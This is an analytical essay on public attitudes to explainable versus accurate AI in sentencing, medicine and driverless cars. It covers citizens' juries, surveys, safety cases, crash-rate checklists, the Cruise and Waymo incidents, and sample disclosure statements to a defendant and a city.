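In the medical scenarios, jurors thought mainly about the outcome. They reasoned that a stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly and can hear the reasons later. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". They also thought an explanation would be of limited use to patients, who couldn't change the facts behind the decision.

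In the criminal justice scenario, jurors wanted explanations so that offenders could challenge a decision, learn what to change and see that there was no bias. They also distrusted the data, and one wrote that accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. This is a sensible response to an accuracy figure of 95%, since police records are an imperfect measure of offending. Other jurors chose system C because they thought it would reduce the risk to the public or remove individual officers' bias.

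Simple public formulas predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, so courts don't face the trade-off that the jurors did. The jurors who chose system C because it was 20 percentage points more accurate would have had much less reason to choose it if all three systems had been equally accurate.

None of the scenarios involved driving, where no readable alternative exists. Driving resembles stroke diagnosis in that decisions are urgent, mistakes can kill and people agree on what a good outcome is, so the jurors might well have put accuracy first there too.

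The juries' design may have influenced the votes. For the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, but for the others they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts rather than from job applicants or offenders. The ICO also acknowledges that the questions may have led jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. Some industry representatives who discussed the results doubted that jurors would have voted the same way if they had imagined being a misdiagnosed patient.

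The groups were also small. On job shortlisting, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B.

### How stakes and accuracy change the answers

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,475 people similar questions in seven studies. In the first five, people rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable or understandable. In the last two, they had to weigh explanation against accuracy by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse.

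| Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170 Americans | 20 uses of AI | Median importance from 2 out of 5 for organising pictures to 5 for reviewing parole |
| 258 Americans and 246 Britons, in two representative samples | The same uses | Average importance of 3.70 and 3.68; about 1.5 points higher for high stakes than for low |
| 84 Americans | Five uses, with the stakes and the scarcity of resources varied | Higher importance when stakes were high or resources scarce |
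| 261 Americans, representative | The same five uses, with accuracy from 60% to 90% | Slightly lower importance for more accurate systems, but at least 3.72 at every level |
| 112 Americans | The slider, for the same five uses | An average preference for accuracy |
| 1,344 Americans, representative | The same slider, with one combination of stakes and scarcity per person | An average preference for accuracy, very slightly stronger for high stakes |

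In the first study, half the participants read about systems that made decisions and half about systems that only made recommendations to a person. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so the GDPR's distinction between fully automated decisions and others seems to have mattered little to them.

When the stakes were high, people rated explanations as more important but were also more willing to give them up. These results are compatible, because someone who might be refused a vaccine during a dangerous outbreak wants both a correct decision and a reason for it, and may want the correct decision more. People can rate an explanation as important without giving anything up for it, so the rating can't show what they would sacrifice.

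The preference for accuracy was modest. In both slider studies, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and answers varied so much that many people must have leaned towards explanation. Nussberger and colleagues warn that their instructions defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes, and that the word "mistakes" may have made accuracy more attractive.

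The five uses in the slider studies were allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and giving standby passengers seats on a flight. None involved criminal justice. People rated explanations most important for parole, but only on a question that didn't ask them to give up anything in exchange. The studies therefore neither contradict the juries' votes on offenders nor show that people would give up explanations in sentencing.

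### Recent surveys on courts and cars

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American research organisation, surveys registered voters every year. In 2025, 62% had some or a great deal of confidence in their state courts, according to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*. But only 31% believed that AI would "help state courts work faster and more efficiently", and 18% didn't know, as 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports. NCSC's *State of the State Courts* (2024) mentions growing support for "AI and technology in courts" in its summary of that year's poll, but this could include support for video hearings.

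A survey by Rev, a company that sells AI transcription to lawyers, had the more favourable headline that over half of Americans believe AI benefits the courts. Yet only 10% of respondents thought AI should recommend the length of a prison sentence, while 72% thought it should not, and only 10% supported using AI to predict whether someone will reoffend. These low levels of support are somewhat more believable than the headline because Rev has a commercial interest only in the headline.

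American courts have used scores to predict reoffending for decades, so most respondents declined to support something that already exists, perhaps without knowing it. In Britain, YouGov polling for a 2018 report by the RSA, a charity that promotes public debate, found that only 9% of people were aware of automated decision systems in criminal justice. A question about "AI" may also make people think of something very different from these scores, which can be as simple as a formula with six inputs.

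People are wary of driverless cars too. In early 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA reported that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier, and that about six in ten were afraid to. These answers don't show whether a better explanation or crash record would change anyone's mind.

### Why jurors and survey respondents may disagree

The juries and a recent survey differ most clearly on medicine. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. For the two medical decisions put to the British juries, about 90% of jurors had chosen the system that gave no explanation.

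The survey respondents and the jurors lived in different countries, answered seven years apart, and were asked different questions. The survey measured comfort with AI in medicine. The jurors chose between three AI systems and could not vote for a human doctor, so a juror could dislike all three and still prefer the most accurate. The jurors also knew how accurate each system was supposed to be, and had spent days listening to experts and to one another.

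Hearing the evidence may have changed some jurors' minds, but the votes can't show how many, because the jurors had answered a different question beforehand, about comfort. A better test would be to ask the jurors, and a similar group that heard no evidence, the same question before and after the hearings. If only the jurors' answers changed, the hearings would be the likely cause.

Wording can affect people's answers even when the facts stay the same. Organisers could describe system C as "right 95% of the time" or as "wrong about one person in 20, who will never find out why". Both are accurate, but the second makes it easier to imagine being that person. If a survey used only one description, its results would partly reflect that choice of wording.

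### Whether people hold machines to a higher standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. A judge can give reasons for a sentence without knowing how far a hunch or a prejudice influenced it. In a 2018 report, a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object to this rule. Applied literally, it would keep driverless cars off the road no matter how few people they injured, and human drivers couldn't meet it either.

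Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind people give one another, such as an account of which factors mattered and how much. In their view, the standard should depend on what is at stake and be the same whether a person or a machine decides.

Psychologists have found evidence that people can misreport their own reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other picture and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Yet Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Their explanation, reported by Young (2022) for the British Psychological Society, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people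 decide.

In settings where humans usually explain their decisions, most jurors in Manchester and Coventry wanted a similar explanation from AI. Only one juror thought AI decisions needed explaining in settings where a human would not normally explain them.

People who defend a stricter standard for machines usually argue that we can question a human decision-maker, appeal against the decision and hold someone responsible. Zerilli and colleagues reply that appeals are narrower than they seem, since higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. They also argue that the threat of punishment exists to correct bad human motives, which machines don't have. But responsibility also determines whom an injured person can claim compensation from and who has a reason to fix the fault, and with a driverless car that has to be the company.

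Asking people to explain a choice can also affect what they choose next. In follow-ups to the experiment with the faces, people who chose again tended to pick the face they had mistakenly defended, so the reasons they gave were a good guide to their second choice even though they were false about the first. Similarly, a judge who cites unemployment as a reason for a long sentence can expect criticism if they ignore it in the next case. Using LIME to list the inputs that were important to a model's decision doesn't change how the model decides later cases.

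In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but argues that its hidden processes are more dangerous. Human minds are opaque in much the same way everywhere, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems differ in their data and goals, change quickly and may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. The school bus cases fit this argument. Human drivers who pass a stopped bus are presumably inattentive or impatient, whereas Waymo says its cars sometimes drove on because they calculated that they were in the bus's way.

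Hill's argument is weaker for risk scores. A fixed formula gives identical files the same score, while the bail judges in Kleinberg's study differed greatly in leniency.

A better reason to expect more from a risk score than from a judge is that a court can test the score. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard could be justified where machines can do much better than people, but they knew of nobody who had claimed that machines can be much more transparent than people. For risk scores, that claim is easy to defend. A court can rerun the formula with only the defendant's age changed, but it can't have the same judge sentence the same defendant again with no memory of the first time.

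### Whether an explanation would help the people who want one

The jurors wanted explanations for particular purposes, but their votes can't show whether explanations would achieve those purposes. They wanted offenders to be able to challenge decisions, but in the British credit experiment, people who saw the exact rule challenged fewer of the bad refusals. They wanted offenders to learn what to change, but a defendant can't change his age or his past arrests. They also wanted proof that decisions were unbiased, yet most of the law students who read a misleading explanation of a bail model trusted the model, although it used race.

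The jurors also voted on explanations that were assumed to be accurate, since anyone could trace system A's reasoning from start to end. Their votes therefore support readable formulas more clearly than they support post-hoc explanations of opaque models. Some jurors had doubts even about accurate explanations, which they thought might be too complex to understand or might come when people were in no state to take them in.

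A future citizens' jury could test explanations before voting on them. The organisers could hand out case files, some with planted errors, and include an explanation in half of the files. Jurors would decide which decisions to challenge, then learn how many errors they had caught with and without explanations. They would then vote on how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

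## Reporting results to the public so that confidence is justified

People mostly learn about risk scores and driverless cars from what companies, courts and agencies publish. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that publishing information isn't enough. It must also be accessible, intelligible, usable for people's own purposes and assessable, meaning that people can check whether it is true.

Spiegelhalter applies these requirements to algorithms. One of his examples is Addenbrooke's, an English hospital that narrowly missed three stars in a rating scheme built from layers of scores and rules. Its chief executive blamed delayed discharges and cancelled operations, but the hospital would have received three stars if four more of its 417 junior doctors had kept to the limits on working hours. Compliance would then have been 94.7%, which the scheme rounded up to 95%, and the extra point would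 have carried through to the final rating. Although the rules determined the rating exactly, it took a lot of work by hand to find out what would have changed it, so they were of little use to a hospital that wanted to know how to improve.

Spiegelhalter also separates claims made by an algorithm from claims made about it. "This defendant has an 80% chance of being arrested again" is a claim by a risk score. "Judges make better decisions with this score" is a claim about it, and usually comes from someone who wants courts to use it. Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, proposes evaluating algorithms in four phases, as regulators do with medicines. Applied to courts and cars, the phases might look like this:

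| Phase | Medicine | Risk score | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First safety tests on people | Accuracy on past cases | Simulated driving |
| 2 | Effect on selected patients | Comparison with people's predictions | Comparison with human drivers in test situations |
| 3 | Randomised trial | Trial in which judges see the score in only some cases | Comparison of crash rates on the same streets |
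| 4 | Watch for long-term side effects | Regular checks against new outcomes | Regular checks after each software update |

A system can do badly in an early phase of testing and still help. Spiegelhalter describes a trial of a program for diagnosing abdominal pain, with 40 junior doctors and more than 5,000 patients. The program was only 64% accurate, and its diagnoses of appendicitis were wrong more than half the time. It very rarely corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, admissions and operations fell by more than 45%, apparently because the forms and the computer encouraged doctors to commit to a diagnosis. An accurate system can also fail to help, so an accuracy figure can't support a claim that a score improves sentencing.

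### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Organisations often leave out the margin of error because they fear losing people's trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles, Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague wording, such as that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower, while giving a numerical range reduced trust very little.

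People react more strongly when they learn that the evidence itself is poor. In 2021 Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, than people told nothing about its quality. Those told that it was high quality responded much like those told nothing.

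This suggests that people assume the evidence is good unless someone warns them. If a court omits the weaknesses of a risk score, people may therefore trust the score more than it deserves. Admitting the weaknesses would probably reduce that trust. Neither team studied courts or cars, and people may react differently when a number affects their own freedom.

### How a safety case works

Before a new driving system has a crash rate to report, the company developing it can present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the outline of one in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five narrower claims support it, including that the vehicles stay safe when a part fails. The outline doesn't contain the evidence, so readers can judge whether these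 are the right claims to make but not whether they are true.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) gives much more detail about a single claim. It isn't a full safety case, but it has the main ingredients of one:

| Part | Waymo's test |
|---|---|
| Claim | When another road user suddenly creates a danger, the car avoids collisions and serious injuries at least as well as a sober driver who is watching the road |
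| Argument | The car and a model of such a driver face the same simulated situations. The car must do at least as well in every group of situations, so that strength in one can't hide weakness in another |
| Evidence | The number of collisions and likely serious injuries for each |
| What would defeat it | A common danger missing from the tests, a simulator that flatters the car, or a model driver who reacts too slowly |

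The model driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening that time, and does so for dangers involving pedestrians and cyclists. The standard is high in one respect, because the model is always attentive and Waymo (2022) acknowledges that no person is. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it drove the car that had to respond. But the test covers only dangers that other people create, and doesn't show whether the car should have been driving more cautiously beforehand.

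UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle has to cover. It doesn't specify a maximum crash rate. The company chooses its claims, supports them, and keeps measuring whether they hold once the cars are in service. For example, a company that claims its cars almost always wait for school buses has to keep count of the times they don't. An independent assessor must examine the case, but may work for the same company if they are separate from the developers.

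A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe. The review also criticised the independent adviser for failing to do its job properly. A city that receives a safety case should ask what the assessor tried to disprove and what the company changed as a result.

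### A checklist for crash rates

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its crash rate can support or undermine the safety case, but small choices in the calculation can change the result a lot. In *RAVE Checklist* (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) make 15 recommendations for comparing crash rates. The group included staff from Waymo and Cruise and researchers from insurers and universities.

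Five recommendations concern the quality of the comparison. For example, researchers should count the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers, and where doubt remains they should choose the method that makes the driverless cars look worse. Another five concern openness. Researchers should give enough detail that someone with the same data could repeat the calculation. The rest concern interpretation. For example, a study of injury crashes can't support a claim about deaths, because fatal crashes have different causes.

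The checklist also recommends giving crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one company's cars go 1 million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for human drivers in the same area. Another company's cars go 500,000 miles, compared with 250,000 for human drivers in their area. Both companies' cars go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than human drivers, but the first company's have 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second's have 50% fewer.

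One weakness of the checklist is that it requires researchers to account for differences in how people report crashes, but only recommends accounting for differences in where and when the cars drive. The second kind of difference can be the larger problem, as it was for the two human benchmarks for San Francisco.

Outsiders can't check most companies' crash rates because they don't know how many miles the cars have driven. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that federal crash reports don't include mileage. The researchers work for Waymo, which already publishes its mileage, but their proposals would constrain Waymo too. They want companies to give independent researchers access to data and to justify the period a study covers, which would make it harder to end a study when the results look good.

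### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact and didn't detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, according to a law firm's review that Cruise published. The staff giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

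Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day. But the company's written report, which had to describe what happened after the crash, left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise didn't correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash. The video was accessible, and an expert could have assessed it, but a nine-panel clip is hard to understand for someone who doesn't know what to look for. A single spoken sentence would have been enough to tell viewers about the dragging.

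California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company then stopped all its driving. Its chief executive and other leaders left, and Fortune (2024) reports that it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Chapman (2024) reports in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that the federal regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

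The law firm Cruise had hired found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The review focused on the meetings and the charge on the written report, which may explain part of the difference. Still, anyone who read only the review would have gotten a milder account than the one Cruise later accepted.

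### What Waymo said about Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo contacted the regulator the same day and published a statement within a week. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes the crash and adds that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her harder. Readers can check some of this against the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

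| Waymo's claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The car was going about 17 mph | NTSB gives the same speed |
| It braked hard and hit her at under 6 mph | NTSB confirms the braking but gives no impact speed |
| An attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph | Waymo cites a "peer-reviewed model" but doesn't name it or give its inputs |
| She stood up and walked to the sidewalk | NTSB confirms that she walked to the curb, and reports minor injuries |

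The third claim makes the crash look like evidence of safety. The model is probably the attentive driver from Waymo's collision tests, in which case the estimated impact speed depends heavily on that driver's reaction time. Suppose the car and the human driver both brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. To slow from 17 to 6 mph, the Waymo must have started braking about 3.2 metres before the point of impact. A driver who hit her at 14 mph would have started about 1.2 metres before it, roughly a quarter of a second later than the Waymo. A driver who braked a tenth of a second later than the Waymo would have hit her at about 10 mph, and one who braked 0.4 seconds later, at almost 17 mph.

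The comparison also seems to assume that the human driver would have been going as fast as the Waymo. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route. By the same rough calculation, someone who approached at 12 mph and reacted a quarter of a second later than the Waymo would have hit her at about 2 mph, more gently than the Waymo did. (These sums ignore the child's own movement.)

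The federal regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the children nearby, and whether it kept to the speed limits (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The limit at the scene was 25 mph, but the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Neither Waymo's statement nor the NTSB's account gives the car's speed inside that zone.

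Waymo was far more open than Cruise had been, and its comparison may be correct. The company could let others check the comparison by naming the model, publishing its inputs and giving the impact speed for a range of reaction times and approach speeds. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, also wants Waymo to release the video. The NTSB has footage from a school's surveillance camera as well as the car's cameras, so its final report may settle some of these points without relying on Waymo alone.

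### A statement to a defendant

A court could send a defendant a one-page statement with the risk score. This example uses the toy formula, which gives a high rating only to people under 25 with many prior arrests. The test results are invented.

> You have a high risk rating. The formula predicts that 80 of every 100 people with your rating will be arrested again within two years. We checked this prediction on 400 people in this county who had the same rating and were released. Police arrested 72 of every 100 within two years and did not arrest the other 28. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 68 and 76 in 100, so the formula overstates the risk for people with your rating. You got this rating because you are under 25 and your file lists many arrests. If either fact were different, your rating would not be high. The formula ignores everything else, including your job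 and any treatment you have completed. We do not know whether you will be arrested again, how often the rating is wrong about people who stayed in jail, or how many people committed crimes without being arrested. Researchers at the state university, paid by the county, checked the formula and these results, and you can ask the clerk for their report. You can check the attached list of arrests and your date of birth, and if something is wrong, you can tell your lawyer before the hearing. You can also ask us to recalculate the score with any changes you choose. Even if all the facts are right, you can argue that the formula leaves out something important.

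The third paragraph gives the kind of explanation that the EU's highest court suggested for credit decisions. It also mentions what the formula leaves out, because people may otherwise assume that it considers everything relevant. Spiegelhalter's team learned this from an online tool that estimated the age of a person's heart. In three days, 2.9 million people used it, and many were annoyed that it ignored exercise, which it did because the medical records it was based on contained no information on fitness.

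The final sentence is there because of the British credit experiment, and may encourage defendants to question the rule as well as the arithmetic.

A court's public statement about COMPAS could give the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants on its first page, but it couldn't list what produced a score of 8, because the weights are secret. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) found a similar problem in Britain, where information about criminal justice tools, even when available, is often insufficient for a satisfactory evaluation. A court that tried to write the statement before adopting a scoring tool would find out which evidence it lacked.

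### A statement to a city

The second statement comes from an invented robotaxi company whose cars have illegally passed school buses.

> Between January and June, our cars illegally passed six stopped school buses in your city. Nobody was hurt. We had changed our software in January to prevent this, but the change did not fully work. Our cars met stopped school buses about 120,000 times, so they illegally passed about 1 in 20,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from 1 in 55,000 to 1 in 9,000. With the old software, it was 24 in 60,000, or 1 in 2,500. In four of the six cases, a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus was not loading children. We have not found the cause of the other two. We do not know how often human drivers in your city pass stopped buses, so we cannot say whether our cars do better. The school district compared our list with recordings from its bus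 cameras, which had caught three of the six cases and none that we had missed. Some buses have no camera, and nobody outside the company has checked our count of 120,000. The city and the school district can ask for the video, the software version and the remote worker's answer in any case. Anyone can report a case to the city, and we will answer publicly within ten days. If our cars illegally pass four or more buses in a month, we will stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the city agrees that we can resume.

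The limit of four makes the company's claim testable. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000 and the cars meet 20,000 stopped buses a month, chance alone would produce four or more illegal passes in only about 2% of months. With a limit of two, the cars would reach the limit in about 26% of months at that same rate. The city may reasonably prefer the stricter limit anyway, since a missed fault could kill a child, while a false alarm would lose the company some fares.

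The statement leaves out the company's overall crash record because a low crash rate is almost no evidence about this fault. A real company might be tempted to add a headline like TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

### Whether disclosure misleads or overwhelms people

Both statements contain a lot of numbers for a frightened defendant or a busy council member. More detail can make things worse, as it did for people who saw the formula in the apartment-price experiment. Spiegelhalter suggests presenting the information in layers. Predict, a website about survival after breast cancer surgery, starts with a short summary in words, then offers charts and numbers, a description of the methods, the mathematics and finally the code. If a report on a sentencing tool were layered this way, a defendant could read one page while an expert witness checked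 the formula.

An organisation can also use a layered report to hide bad news. If Cruise had put the dragging in an appendix, the company would in a sense have disclosed it, but an official might not have read that far. The first page should therefore contain anything that could change what the reader does next, which is why the city learns in the opening paragraph that the fix didn't fully work.

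Journalists and officials will shorten even a one-page statement, sometimes badly. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) introduced the Insurance Institute's study by saying that Waymo's crash rate was lower "especially in the city of San Francisco", but the same page gives a much smaller reduction there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. A city can reduce the risk of such errors by asking for its own figure in the first lines of the statement.

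An accurate statement can also produce the wrong amount of trust. The defendant's statement is polite and discloses its faults, which could make people less inclined to object, as the explanations in the Dublin study did. A court should therefore test it on volunteers first, using some files with planted errors. If the statement made the volunteers less likely to object to the errors, the court would have to rewrite it, even if they liked it.

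The opposite problem arises where people already distrust the source. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* warns that disclosure can then feed misunderstandings, and that outside reviewers don't help unless people trust them too. A defendant may see researchers paid by the county as part of the system that is about to punish him. Letting public defenders choose the reviewers would help, even if the county still paid. Similarly, the school district's cameras caught three of the cases in the city's statement, so parents don't have to take the company's word for those. They still rely on the company for the 120,000 encounters, and the city could ask for an outside count next.
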